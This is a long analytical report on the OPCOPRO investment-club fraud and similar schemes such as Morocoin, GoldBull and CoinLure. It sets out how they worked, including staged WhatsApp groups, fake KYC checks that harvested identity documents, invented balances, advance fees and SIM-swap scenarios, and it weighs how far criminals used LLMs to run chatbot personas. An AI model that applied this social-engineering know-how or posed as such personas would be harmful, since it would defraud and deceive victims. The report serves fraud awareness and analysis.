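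Accounts differ on whether victims also had to provide a selfie. Hackread reports that they did, and Salmon mentions "biometric photos", both drawing on Check Point's research. Check Point's own report does not include a selfie in its list of what the app collected. It mentions one only in a later section on risks to employers, as a "liveness" selfie, which is meant to prove that a live person is in front of the camera. The selfie matters because a thief with both the document and a matching photo of its owner's face can pass more identity checks than one with the document alone.

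Victims then paid by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The three cryptocurrency wallets that Check Point lists were for USDC and USDT, digital currencies designed to stay worth one US dollar each. Fraudsters who take payment in them run less risk of the money losing value before they spend it. The currencies are also easy to explain to a newcomer, because 1,000 units are worth about $1,000.

It is not known how OPCOPRO's victims obtained the coins. According to FinCEN, victims of similar frauds have taken money from savings or retirement accounts, bought cryptocurrency through a well-established exchange and sent it to a wallet the scammers control. Every company involved before that last transfer may be genuine. A bank can sometimes stop or recall a transfer if the customer reports it quickly, but nobody can simply reverse a completed cryptocurrency payment.

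The profits shown in the app encouraged victims to deposit more. They also made victims think they had more to lose. Someone who has deposited $5,000 and sees $23,500 on the screen may hesitate to anger the people who control the account.

In its section on employers, Check Point writes that the operators followed a run of "wins" with a sudden crisis, telling victims that they owed the platform money and had to pay to "unlock" their profits. This would be an advance fee, a payment demanded before a withdrawal, which the fraudsters also steal. Such fees are common at the end of investment frauds, but Check Point gives no example from OPCOPRO. It does not mention such a demand in its account of the app's deposit stage, or describe what happened when a victim tried to withdraw money.

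### What victims lost

A victim's direct loss was whatever he had deposited, including any later payments prompted by the fake profits. Someone who deposited $5,000 and saw $23,500 lost $5,000, though he may well feel that he lost the larger sum.

The harm from the stolen identity documents is harder to measure. People can cancel a bank card in minutes, but an identity number often stays the same for life. The operators could use the documents to impersonate victims or sell copies to any number of other criminals. Because the identity check came before the deposit, people who grew suspicious when asked for money had already handed over their documents. Those who then refused to deposit may not think of themselves as victims, and a count of stolen deposits would miss them.

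Check Point also warns of recovery scams, in which someone offers to recover a victim's lost money for a fee and then steals the fee. The operators were well placed to run one, or to sell their records to someone who would. They knew each victim's name and roughly how much that person could raise. A supposed investigator or lawyer could sound well informed by quoting the exact balance the app had shown, and could make a large fee look reasonable by offering to recover the invented profits along with the deposit. No recovery scam against an OPCOPRO victim is on record. Check Point advises people who have paid or sent documents to tell the platform and their bank or exchange, and to watch for misuse of their identity.

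### Break-ins that Check Point imagined

The other harms in Check Point's report are to victims' employers, and all of them are hypothetical scenarios. The most detailed is the help-desk call at two on a Sunday morning. In another, the operators use a victim's identity document to persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card they control, known as SIM swapping. They then receive the security codes that the victim's employer sends by text message and use them to log in to the employer's email or other systems.

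In a third scenario, the victim owes the platform money, and the "expert" offers to cancel the debt in return for a small favour at work, such as installing a "diagnostic tool" on a company laptop or passing on an internal document. Check Point also suggests that the app could send urgent notifications that trick employees into revealing passwords, but does not report that it did so.

Infosecurity Magazine and Hackread both described these scenarios, but neither reported an actual case. Infosecurity Magazine attributed the claims to Check Point and wrote that the scammers "could" do these things. Hackread was less cautious, calling the fallout "a total nightmare" in which the criminals "can" take over a phone number or deceive an office's IT desk.

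SIM swaps and help-desk fraud happen elsewhere, and a good photograph of an identity document would help with both. But the operators would also need to know the victim's employer and phone company, which the app is not known to have collected, and to deal with staff who might ask for further proof. They might have learned some of these details in weeks of friendly chat, or found the employer's name on LinkedIn. Breaking into a company is different work from collecting deposits, so selling the documents to specialists may have been the easier way to profit from them.

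## The view that AI has made a new kind of fraud

Check Point presents OPCOPRO as an early example of a new class of financial fraud. Go reports two of its experts as saying that such fraud builds an artificial world around the victim instead of relying on malware or crude phishing pages. Earlier investment-club scams did not use malware either. Check Point's more interesting claim is that AI lets a few people run a fraud that used to take many, and then repeat it under another name in another country.

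### The argument, step by step

The argument starts from the work needed to win someone's trust. Somebody has to write to the victim every day for weeks, remember what he has said, answer him at odd hours and stay in character. In a group of about 90, somebody also has to keep dozens of staged members talking. According to Check Point, doing this by hand would take "a large, disciplined human workforce". That limits the size of the fraud, because every extra victim who wants to chat takes up more of a worker's time.

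LLMs are supposed to remove the limit, because they can keep each persona's manner consistent and reply within seconds. If Check Point is right, each operator should be able to run more groups with fewer workers in each.

The private chats are the best test of whether AI has made a new kind of fraud. Operators can paste one script into 20 groups without any AI, but a man who says he is worried about his daughter's university fees has to be answered individually. Records from a seized server that showed five people conducting thousands of such conversations would strongly support Check Point's view, while evidence that a large staff typed the replies would count against it.

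Operators who wanted to take a Hebrew-language fraud to Poland used to need people who wrote good Polish. Now they can ask an LLM for the Polish text, and Check Point expects it to be culturally adapted as well as fluent. The same fraud should then open in many languages at about the same time, including languages with few speakers for hire. A slow spread from country to country as the operators found staff would suggest that they still depended on human speakers.

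AI can also produce a scam's websites, portraits and the outer shell of its app. *An AI investment scam journey*, a page on Moneysmart, the Australian government's consumer-finance site, describes scammers using AI to make news articles, reviews and networks of websites because they know that many people research an investment before paying. They also plant material for AI-generated search answers to pick up. Since this material takes so little work to make, operators can be expected to drop a brand name soon after the first warnings about it and return under a new one with much the same pages.

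Check Point attributes many of the flaws that exposed OPCOPRO, such as stray Arabic words in Hebrew messages, to the limits of AI at the time. It expects such flaws to become rarer as the technology improves. People who rely on bad grammar and clumsy websites to spot fraud would then miss it.

LLMs have improved a good deal since October 2025, so a group started today should already contain fewer such slips. No one seems to have published a comparison, and a fair one would be hard to make, because researchers who find groups by their language errors will miss the groups without them. Victims' complaints would be a better starting point, since people notice that they have lost money whether or not the messages were well written.

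A better LLM would not fix some of OPCOPRO's flaws. The company would still have no licence, and its staged members would still not answer the phone. A better LLM could have corrected the company's misspelled name in the press release, but only if somebody had asked it to check.

Check Point overstates parts of this argument. It writes that AI removes the need for a large workforce "entirely" and that the automated system ran without inconsistency, but the same report later lists inconsistencies. Elsewhere it says more modestly that the work would have been difficult for human operators alone. That claim is enough for the argument, because a fraud that needs five people instead of 50 can still spread much further than before.

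### Has anyone reused the operation?

Check Point calls OPCOPRO "a large, reusable fraud operation" and says the operation's templates allow fast rebranding and reuse in other regions. Check Point's evidence is a generic app and five nearly identical websites. The websites show that the operators could copy a site, which is easy, but all five carried the OPCOPRO name, so they don't show that the operators had changed brands. Both versions of the app also belonged to OPCOPRO, and Check Point reports only one backend.

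The app's unused permissions are a slightly better clue, since other apps may have come from the same template. But honest developers also buy or copy templates and leave unneeded parts in them.

Check Point names no second brand, and none has come to light since. Better evidence of reuse would be another brand's app loading its pages from the same backend, another fake broker collecting deposits in the same wallets, or the same "Professor James" portrait appearing in a Polish chat group. Check Point published the technical details needed to search for such a match, so another security company could find one if it exists. The operators may equally have replaced everything, which would make a match very hard to find.

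Copying the groups also requires many phone numbers, because every WhatsApp account needs one, and AI does not remove that obstacle. If a group of 90 has 89 staged members and each account is used only once, 100 groups need 8,900 numbers. Operators can reduce that total by putting the same accounts into several groups, and they can avoid needing SIM cards by using internet calling numbers, as OPCOPRO did.

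Criminals can also rent phone numbers in bulk. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly review of online crime, describes a Latvian network that ran 40,000 SIM cards in 1,200 devices and rented them to other criminals. By the same arithmetic, that is enough for about 450 groups. Police arrested the seven suspects in October 2025, and nothing connects them to OPCOPRO. Europol thinks fraud networks can rebuild themselves indefinitely as long as they can buy and activate SIM cards in bulk. So a quick relaunch may depend as much on the older trade in SIM cards as on AI.

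### Similar operations in 2026

Infoblox's *Banners, Bots and Butchers* (February 2026) describes the closest parallel. Infoblox, which analyses internet address traffic, noticed people in Japan visiting a suspicious cluster of web addresses. They had followed advertisements that impersonated financial experts or promised access to the best investment AI, and the sites sent them on to messaging apps.

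Infoblox's researchers then posed as victims in three campaigns. They chatted with the supposed expert and the expert's assistant, then joined a "class" where a teacher gave investment advice and fellow students reported their profits. Members earned points towards prizes, including a massage chair. The researchers stopped before paying anything and relied on Japanese news reports for the later stages. According to those reports, victims first bought real shares through genuine apps, later sent money directly to the scammers, and finally had to pay a "release fee" for profits that did not exist.

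The professor, the assistant and the admiring crowd from OPCOPRO also appear in these frauds, but here the evidence of reuse is much stronger. Infoblox linked more than 23,000 web addresses, in over 100 clusters, to the frauds and repeatedly found the same site structure. One address imitating YouTube's name served one advertisement aimed at Japanese speakers and an older one aimed at Spanish speakers. Infoblox thinks several criminal groups were probably using a shared kit or service.

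The evidence that AI ran the chats is weaker. The researchers inferred it from recycled questions, instant replies at any hour and conversations that continued smoothly after an accidental change of language. Night shifts or simple scripted bots could explain the first two, but the change of language looks like an LLM or automatic translation. Infoblox says at one point that such frauds no longer need teams of people, but elsewhere says only that the model could become faster and cheaper if criminals developed it further.

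Software can also invent and register web addresses in bulk without an LLM. The criminals typically dropped the random-looking addresses after about four months and kept the more convincing ones for at least a year. This matches the disposability Check Point predicts, but web addresses are only one cheap part of a brand.

The evidence on languages is mixed. Japan and South Korea were among the countries hit hardest, and Infoblox saw the campaigns increasingly target English, German and Spanish speakers. This looks more like steady expansion than a launch everywhere at once, although the older Spanish advertisement suggests that the campaigns did not simply spread outwards from Asia.

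In August 2026, *Deepfake Ads Funnel Investors Into WhatsApp Groups Controlled by Fake Financial Analysts* (Kathir, 2026) reported on two more frauds. The security company Group-IB, which did the research, calls them GoldBull and CoinLure.

GoldBull began with deepfake advertisements, AI-made videos that imitate real people. These led to WhatsApp groups in which a "head analyst" told members to buy a particular share, and fake members posted invented profits. More than 20 WhatsApp accounts impersonated the same Australian economist. Unlike the OPCOPRO leaders, the analyst named a real share and a price in advance, because the fraudsters wanted to push the price up and sell to the victims. In one case the analyst told members to buy at $24.79 on 6 November 2025. The price peaked at $27.87 in December and had fallen to $14.27 by February.

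Group-IB attributes the advertisements to AI but does not say that AI ran the groups, so GoldBull is poor evidence that AI runs such groups. It does show why another fraud like OPCOPRO might go unnoticed. Visitors from Australia who clicked on the advertisements reached the fraudsters on WhatsApp, while visitors from elsewhere landed on harmless websites, so a researcher outside Australia would have seen nothing wrong.

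CoinLure is closer to OPCOPRO's final stage, with fake trading platforms, invented returns and a false KYC check. Starting from one confirmed platform, Group-IB found 23 others with the same contact details, as well as 208 web addresses on the same server address. The shared contact details are good evidence that the same people ran the platforms, but the shared server address is weaker evidence, since hosting companies often put unrelated customers' sites on one machine.

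Group-IB estimates the network's revenue at $187 million by extrapolating from the roughly $90,000 it traced to one platform to all 208. But $90,000 × 208 is about $18.7 million, a tenth of the published figure. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that every platform was fraudulent and earned as much as the one Group-IB examined.

Some of the confirmed platform's cryptocurrency addresses had been active since 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year, so criminals may have been running this kind of network before good LLMs were widely available. Check Point's argument would explain why many brands share templates, but so would ordinary copying.

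Neither Infoblox nor Group-IB mentions OPCOPRO, and nobody has published a server, wallet or web address that links it to any of these operations. Their findings support Check Point's view of where investment fraud is heading, but do not show that OPCOPRO's operators moved on to other schemes. SC Media's *AI-powered investment fraud schemes targeting Gulf markets* reports Group-IB's warning that the two schemes could spread to the Gulf.

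A case described by Trend Micro, another security company, better fits the prediction that fraud will need fewer workers. In that case, a criminal used an AI model as a "co-worker" to write posts and set up servers for a campaign of political influence and fraud. Trend Micro concluded that AI had drastically cut the resources needed. But the takings were modest: the criminal cracked 29 administrator accounts, infiltrated one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet.

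### Others who hold the view

INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, also refers to "the industrialization of fraud". In its March 2026 threat assessment, it warns that agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, can run a complete fraud campaign. Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025* adds that INTERPOL expects fraud to grow sharply over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is more available and it takes little to get started. But INTERPOL's secretary general also blames cheap digital tools and closer cooperation between criminals, and the organisation says hundreds of thousands of people are in scam centres, many of them trafficked.

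Europol comes closest to Check Point's prediction about labour, as it expects an "autonomous digital workforce" to replace labour-intensive fraud operations. The current uses it describes are more modest. Criminals use AI to help with coding and to write scripts for call-centre workers, and voice chatbots screen potential victims before a person takes over. Europol is not quite consistent about how far criminals have adopted agentic AI. In its chapter on fraud it calls the technology a developing driver of crime, but in its outlook it says that criminals have already begun using such systems for entire operations, and gives no example there. Its assessment draws mainly on intelligence from investigations in 2025, so it may not reflect more recent changes.

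The UN Office on Drugs and Crime treats AI as one part of a larger criminal economy. Its July 2026 report on organised crime in South-East Asia documented generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*. NDTV's *Cybercrime Gangs Extorted Over $88 Billion In Scams From Asia-Pacific* reports that the office compared scam networks to corporate franchises, with money laundering and trafficking among their services. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, likewise describes syndicates that sell fraud tools to other criminals. A franchise can copy a fraud into a new country by supplying the software, scripts and money launderers, so some of the same rapid reuse would happen even without LLMs.

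*Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study by the American research group C4ADS, provides the most concrete support for Check Point's steps on personas and language. Working with Kinetz, the reporter who told Koorimannil's story, C4ADS interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and examined the software they used. One product, KT Smart Translation, worked on 14 social media platforms and translated more than 100 languages. It included a role-playing chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to which users could add knowledge of a particular industry. Di Girolamo thinks this may let scammers with little education pose as technical experts. A rival product sent automatic replies and helped scammers pass a victim from one colleague to another.

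The makers of that second product evidently expected their customers to keep employing people, since they also sold CloudSeven, a tool that took random screenshots of workers' computers, logged their hours and used AI to report on their behaviour. Di Girolamo suggests that bosses used it to check whether scammers were meeting their quotas.

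## The view that this is an old fraud with new tools

Scammers posing as professors were taking money from people in WhatsApp groups well before the first OPCOPRO text messages. On this view, OPCOPRO was another investment-club scam, and AI changed how the operators made the messages and pictures but not the fraud itself.

Nobody seems to have argued that OPCOPRO in particular is an old fraud with new tools. The closest claim is from the SEC, which sued two similar platforms, Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro, in September 2026. The agency called those platforms high-tech versions of old-fashioned scams, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026). As far as anyone has reported, the SEC has never publicly mentioned OPCOPRO.

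### SEC v. Morocoin

The best-documented parallel is a lawsuit that the SEC filed in a federal court in Colorado on 22 December 2025, 17 days before Check Point published its report. The defendants are seven companies, four of them investment clubs on WhatsApp and three of them supposed cryptocurrency trading platforms (Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor). The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) accuses them of working together from January 2024 to January 2025 to take at least $14 million from American investors. These are allegations, and no ruling on them is known.

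The clubs recruited members through social media advertisements, some of which used deepfake videos of prominent financiers. A "professor" and an "assistant" led each club and sent trading tips that they said came from AI-generated "signals". Some members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the signals, and the SEC believes at least some of them were part of the scheme.

The professors then recommended cryptocurrency and sent members to one of the three platforms. Customers saw live prices and their own balances there, but the SEC says no trading took place. Berge's customer service sent some investors its MSB registration, which was real but did not make the firm legitimate. Cirkor had no licence from the SEC or the National Futures Association, which polices the US derivatives industry, but its website claimed both.

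Most of the losses came from the next stages. The clubs promoted "security token offerings", which they compared to a company's first sale of shares to the public. The tokens supposedly came from three companies working on brain-computer interfaces, satellite communications and humanoid robots, but none of the companies existed. One club's assistant promised a gain of at least 500% in a week. An investor who had handed $50,000 in cash to a courier believed he had made about $300,000.

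Members could also take out a loan from the platform to buy more tokens, with their club as guarantor. The platform lent no real money, but customers had to repay the "loan" with money from outside their accounts before they could withdraw their profits. One woman paid $18,900 in cash, wired another $97,000 and thought she had borrowed $800,000. She believed her investment had made more than $25 million. The fake loan gave the fraudsters a pretext to demand another $800,000 from her. The SEC does not say whether she paid it.

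The clubs used members' loyalty to collect these debts. One assistant warned that the club would go bankrupt unless everyone repaid. A professor called repayment a battle to protect the club's reputation.

Finally, the platforms announced that the SEC was investigating them and would freeze every account for about three years. They gave customers ten days to withdraw their money and offered to speed this up for a fee. Some customers paid, but none of them got any money out, and the platforms then locked everyone out. The complaint therefore documents an example of advance fees, which Check Point mentions for OPCOPRO but does not illustrate.

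The SEC traced $7.4 million in cryptocurrency to 57 investors and $6.6 million in ordinary money to 26. Some investors may be in both groups, so there were at most 83, and they lost an average of at least $169,000 each. The SEC could trace this money because it had bank, company and cryptocurrency records. The records also showed that one person in Beijing had paid to register three of the four clubs, and that money from all three platforms had passed through a single bank account.

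Morocoin's victims had also complained in public. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* mentions members who warned others on social media, and one person who reported a loss of $156,000 to the police. In the same article, Laura D'Allaird, head of the SEC's cyber unit, calls the scheme "an all-too-common form of investment scam". The Hacker News quotes her adding that "fraud is fraud". The charges support her view, since the SEC brought them under laws passed in 1933 and 1934.

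One of the clubs, AI Investment Education Foundation, has already lost a separate case about false statements in an SEC filing. The SEC (2026) announced in April that a court had ordered the club to pay $1,182,254. The club had claimed an office in Denver, but the business that occupied the office had never heard of the club. This was a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant doesn't respond, so nobody contested the evidence. The Morocoin case may well end the same way. A 2024 suit over NanoBit, another supposed trading platform, ended in a default judgment in June 2026, according to the SEC's announcement.

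OPCOPRO's press release also mentioned Denver, but so many fraudsters have used Colorado addresses that this is no reason to suspect a link.

### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

Cryptoaiml took about $12.5 million from more than 300 investors between August 2024 and March 2025, according to the SEC. Romero (2026) describes the complaint in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*. In a WhatsApp group called "Citadel AI Community", someone posed as the real president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, using a biography copied from its website. An "assistant" said she was from Miami and had a Harvard degree. A member who looked up the group's supposed leader would have found a real and very successful financier, whereas a search for OPCOPRO's "Professor James" found nobody.

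Cryptoaiml's organisers also claimed that their AI signals were right 98% of the time, and told some members that Citadel Securities would bear up to 90% of their risk. According to the SEC, some investors sold shares or drew on retirement accounts to take part.

Cryptoaiml's paperwork resembles what OPCOPRO's leaders offered a year later. Within 14 days of setting up the business, Cryptoaiml's organisers had registered it as a money services business and filed a Form D, a notice that the SEC receives but does not approve. The form named a director, "James Peat", who does not appear to exist, and the SEC alleges that someone forged the notarisation of his signature. The website then presented the two filings as proof that the SEC had certified the platform. When investors tried to withdraw, they were told that their accounts were "frozen" and that they would have to pay extra to unlock them.

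TSAI Pro offered to rent customers AI bots that would supposedly trade for them. The SEC says that customers lost more than $2.5 million and that no trading took place there either. As of early October, no court had ruled on the Cryptoaiml allegations.

The SEC has since brought larger cases. In October it sued BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange over investment apps that it says took $130 million, according to Law360's *SEC Claims Crypto Firms' Bogus Filings Fueled $130M Scam*. On 19 November it sued eight Colorado companies over a further $37 million. The companies worked in pairs, each with a supposed adviser and a trading platform, according to EconoTimes' *SEC charges eight entities over alleged $37 million crypto fraud* (2026). Morocoin's clubs and platforms divided the work in much the same way. The SEC's *Eight Entities Used Fake Crypto Asset Trading Platforms* (2026) adds that people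 overseas probably ran the companies.

### Fake platforms and ramp-and-dump schemes

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in *Social Media 'Investment Group' Imposter Scams Continue to Rise* that complaints about such groups have risen sharply since autumn 2023. In July 2025, three months before the first OPCOPRO messages, the FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (2025) warned that some members of these clubs "may be bots or fake accounts". It also reported that complaints mentioning ramp-and-dump fraud had risen by at least 300% from 2024.

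In a ramp-and-dump, as in the GoldBull groups, the shares are real and the fraudsters manipulate their price. They first buy a large holding in a small company whose shares few people trade. Over weeks or months, they tell club members to buy the shares too, often specifying the amount, the time and the price.

Suppose fraudsters buy a million shares at $1 each. Members' orders drive the price up to $5, and the fraudsters sell at an average of $4, for a profit of $3 million. The price then falls back to $1. A member who spent $10,000 at the peak owns 2,000 shares, now worth $2,000.

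That member has lost $8,000 but still has real shares in an account with a genuine broker, and the account shows the loss. On a fake platform, the whole $10,000 is gone as soon as the victim deposits it, though the screen may show a profit. The people running a ramp-and-dump also need a real market and enough buyers to raise the price, and they leave trading records that investigators can examine.

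OPCOPRO was a fake platform. Its leaders discussed real shares in the chat, but they announced their trades after the market had closed, too late to drive up a price that day. The FBI's 300% figure therefore does not measure frauds like OPCOPRO, although the recruitment is much the same. FINRA notes that some groups push both shares and cryptocurrency, so a victim could encounter both frauds in one chat.

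The FBI and FINRA figures come from a period when chatbots were already widely available, so they can't show whether the fraud would have grown without chatbots. Older FBI data, cited in Sophos' *Scammers Also Snuck 7 New Fake Apps Into the Apple and Google Play Stores* (2023), are more useful. Americans reported losing $2.57 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2022, 183% more than the year before. ChatGPT appeared only late in 2022, so this rise came before most criminals could have used a good LLM.

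### OPCOPRO and Morocoin compared

The table sets the SEC's allegations about Morocoin beside Check Point's account of OPCOPRO.

| Feature | Morocoin and its clubs, 2024 to January 2025 | OPCOPRO, from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Social media advertisements, some with deepfake videos | Text messages in a well-known firm's name, Google Ads, Telegram |
| Leaders | A "professor" and an "assistant" in each WhatsApp club | "Professor James" and his assistant "Lily" in a WhatsApp group |
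| Other members | At least some staged | About 90, apparently all staged except the victim |
| Evidence of skill | "AI signals" and screenshots of winning trades | Daily tables of profits, posted after the market closed |
| Official credentials | Real MSB registrations, false SEC and NFA licences | MSB registration and mentions of SEC filings |
| Platform | Three websites with invented balances | An app from the official stores with invented balances |
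| Promised return | At least 500% in a week on one token | 370% to 700% within a few months |
| Identity documents | Not mentioned in the complaint | Required before trading |
| Payment | Bank transfer, cryptocurrency, cash collected by courier | Bank transfer, cryptocurrency |
| Withdrawal | Fake loans to repay, then fees to avoid a "freeze" | Demands to pay to "unlock" profits, with no example given |
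| Known losses | At least $14 million | Unknown |

The sequence is almost the same as Morocoin's: a private group, two experts, a satisfied crowd, borrowed authority and finally a platform with invented profits. OPCOPRO's operators may not have copied Morocoin, since both could have followed a script that was already common.

Some of the differences may come from the sources. The SEC had to prove securities fraud and had little reason to describe identity checks, even if the platforms ran them. Check Point had no bank records, and its report ends before anyone tries to withdraw money.

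The official app and the paid press releases have no counterpart in the Morocoin complaint, though other fraudsters had already used both.

### AI as a sales pitch and AI as a tool

An investment fraud can involve AI because the fraudsters claim to sell it or because they use it themselves. The Morocoin clubs mostly claimed to sell it. One professor said that his AI program had valued the satellite company at $20 billion, and the SEC alleges that the software behind the trading signals did not exist. The deepfake advertisements are the only example the SEC describes of the fraudsters using AI themselves.

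It is easy to confuse fraud that uses AI with fraud that only claims to use it. The Record wrote that the companies had filled the chats with "AI-generated investment tips", but the SEC accuses the companies of lying when they said the tips came from AI.

A fraudster can advertise AI without using it. The SEC alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) against Nathan Fuller that he raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by promising that AI-based bots would trade for them. He began in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. A tally of lawsuits that mention AI would include cases like this one, so it would be a poor measure of how many criminals use LLMs.

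OPCOPRO's leaders advertised an AI trading platform, but Check Point found no trading logic in the app. If Check Point is right about the chats, the operators did use AI to write their messages, and they hid this from victims. A victim might have heard about AI every day without suspecting that the friendly investor messaging him privately was a chatbot.

In October 2024, more than a year before Check Point's report, FINRA warned brokerage firms that fraudsters were already using AI to make images, videos and text for investment clubs. It added that fraudsters might also be using bots to pose as other investors, or would probably do so in future.

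### What may still be new

Check Point's best reply is that AI changed the cost and scale of acting out the fraud, even if the plot is old. The company makes roughly this point when it writes that AI mattered because it "reduced the cost of running high-touch social engineering at scale". A comparison of features cannot refute that because it covers only what victims saw, and a group in which 20 people type all the messages can look the same to them as one in which two people supervise software.

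Morocoin is also a poor baseline for measuring the change. The SEC does not say how many people worked for the clubs or who wrote their messages. The clubs opened more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they may have used LLMs too. Sophos had learned by August 2023, when a victim contacted the company, that scammers were using an AI chat tool, most likely ChatGPT.

The quoted messages are weak evidence that people or crude translation software wrote some of Morocoin's material. One professor told members that brain-computer interfaces could now "unrestrictedly help humans" recover from complex diseases, and cited "the transmission of human civilization" as another use. A good LLM would be unlikely to write such English unless asked to translate very literally. If the other messages were similar, fluent prose was not essential for taking $14 million from Americans, though it might have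 helped.

The Morocoin case weakens Check Point's claim that quick rebranding is part of what AI has made new, because rebranding there required only copying a website and a script. Two of the clubs ran until June 2024, and the other two opened in July under different names. Morocoin and Cirkor both called themselves the "World's First Stablecoin Trading Center" and described their security in nearly identical words. In January 2025, Berge and Cirkor reused the story of a three-year SEC investigation that Morocoin had told the previous June.

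The private chats are harder to explain as copying, because each member needs individual answers. In the Morocoin clubs, the assistants did at least some of this work, and one told an investor to put in at least $1 million. If software did the same job for OPCOPRO well enough to win deposits, the operators had automated the part of the old fraud that took the most labour.

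## How much of the operation did AI run?

Check Point's claims about AI's role in the operation vary widely in strength. The company calls OPCOPRO a "fully synthetic" scam in its summary, but later in the report its researchers "assess" that the operators used automation, including LLMs, and write that many group members "appeared centrally controlled or automated". Security companies usually write "we assess" when they are drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. "Centrally controlled" could also describe a few people running 90 WhatsApp accounts by hand.

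Check Point later drops this caution and states as fact that bots wrote to victims privately. In March 2026 its spokesman, Dave Meister, told Han that the whole group chat was "completely A.I.-generated", and Han then described the moderator and every participant as "A.I. agents". Infosecurity Magazine also stated without qualification that both the leaders and the members were AI-generated.

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "AI-generated". "Professor James" could have a face made by an image generator and a biography written by an LLM, and be called AI-generated even if a person typed all his messages.

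### Three ways to run the chats

Software may have run the personas by passing each incoming message to an LLM and posting the answer in WhatsApp without anyone approving it. The operators would have written the instructions at the start and stepped in only when something went wrong.

Alternatively, people may have run the personas with an LLM's help. A worker would read the victim's message, ask a chatbot for a reply in Lily's voice and paste it into the chat, perhaps after editing it slightly. This is faster than writing from scratch, but somebody still has to be there whenever a victim writes.

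Another possibility is that workers used machine translation to turn prepared scripts into Hebrew. The scripts might be years old and written in Chinese or English. In that case a person, rather than an LLM, decided what to say. The two cases are hard to separate, because modern translation software is itself a kind of AI and some scammers use chatbots to translate.

The operators could have combined all of these. The staged members needed only a script to talk to each other in the main group, so Check Point's argument about saving labour depends mostly on software having run the private chats without human help.

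### When a sign cannot decide

A sign of AI helps distinguish between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose software alone runs 100 fraudulent chat groups, people with an LLM run another 100, and 80 groups of each kind have flawless spelling. A group picked at random has a 50% chance of being run by software alone. If its spelling is flawless, the chance is still 50%, because software alone runs 80 of the 160 groups with flawless spelling.

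Suppose that 60 of the software-run groups answer unexpected questions within seconds at any hour, but only 20 of the others do. If the researcher sees such answers, her group is one of those 80. Software alone runs 60 of them, so the chance that her group is software-run rises to 75%.

The general rule is to multiply the odds by the ratio of the two frequencies:

Flawless spelling: 1 × (80 ÷ 80) = 1, or even odds

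Fast answers to unexpected questions: 1 × (60 ÷ 20) = 3, or three to one

These frequencies are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But the rule explains why a long list of signs can be less informative than it looks, since ten signs like flawless spelling would leave the researcher's estimate unchanged.

### The traces of AI, item by item

The table lists the main traces that Check Point attributes to AI and what each can say about who, or what, ran the chats.

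| Trace | What could have caused it | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Stray Arabic or English words in Hebrew text | An LLM slipping between languages, or faulty machine translation | Any of the three over a Hebrew speaker typing; the Arabic words point slightly towards an LLM |
| Formal prose without typing errors | An LLM, a translated script or careful proofreading | None |
| Instant replies | Automatic answers, prepared scripts or workers pasting text | Software alone, but only if the victim's question was unexpected |
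| Wrong share prices | An LLM inventing a figure, a careless worker or a deliberate lie | None |
| AI-made portraits | An image generator | None, because they concern only the pictures |
| Template websites | An AI website builder, or copying an older site | None |
| Unused app permissions | A reused app template, with or without AI | None |

The stray words are the best evidence that a machine produced the text. An LLM generates text from short pieces of words in many languages, so it occasionally picks a piece from the wrong language. A person is unlikely to mix Hebrew and Arabic by accident, because they have different alphabets and need different keyboard settings. English words are weaker evidence, since an Israeli investor might well write "stop loss" or a company's name in English. Check Point does not say how often either kind of slip occurred.

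An Arabic word in the Hebrew messages suggests that nobody fluent in Hebrew read them before they were posted. This is equally consistent with software running alone and with a foreign worker who could not read Hebrew pasting text from a chatbot.

Strange language can also come from programs much simpler than an LLM. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, created mainly in Pakistan, whose names looked Hindi but made no sense to a Hindi speaker. One name was a consonant repeated three times, followed by another repeated three times. An LLM asked for Hindi names would have done much better. Meta thinks someone used a script to create the accounts in bursts and was storing them for later use.

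Check Point counts both the foreign words and the absence of ordinary typing errors as signs of an LLM. The same messages can show both, but clean prose is weak evidence of whether a person or an LLM was holding the conversation. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam, mainly in Eastern Europe, whose operators wrote in poor English and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to make it read like a native speaker's, so targets would have seen only the polished version.

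Instant replies could be the most useful item on the list, but Check Point doesn't give response times. A person typing 40 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to write a 100-word answer, while pasting a prepared one takes a few seconds. The operators could have prepared answers to the questions that staged members asked the professor. A quick reply is stronger evidence of AI if it answers a victim's question that no script would contain, such as whether to sell his late father's flat.

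The wrong price for Viatris shares is also weak evidence of AI use. LLMs do invent figures, and Check Point interprets the mistake as an example. But fraudsters lied about profits long before LLMs existed, and a worker who reused the previous day's table could have made the same error.

Check Point has a reasonable case that the operators used an image generator for the portraits, because the pictures had unnatural lighting and overly symmetrical faces. It is less sure about the websites and the app, whose flaws it calls consistent with "AI-assisted or low-effort automated generation". Even if AI made all of these, the operators could have hired people to carry on the conversations.

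### A staged group translated from Chinese

The published evidence does not show who ran the chats, so it helps to look at similar frauds where investigators could see more. AI companies can sometimes read what scammers typed into their chatbots, which an outsider in a WhatsApp group cannot see.

OpenAI's *Scam operations*, published on 1 October 2025, the month the OPCOPRO messages began, describes the closest parallel. A group probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write text messages, which it sent in bulk to American phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's. The messages invited people to WhatsApp groups with names similar to that of a real investment firm.

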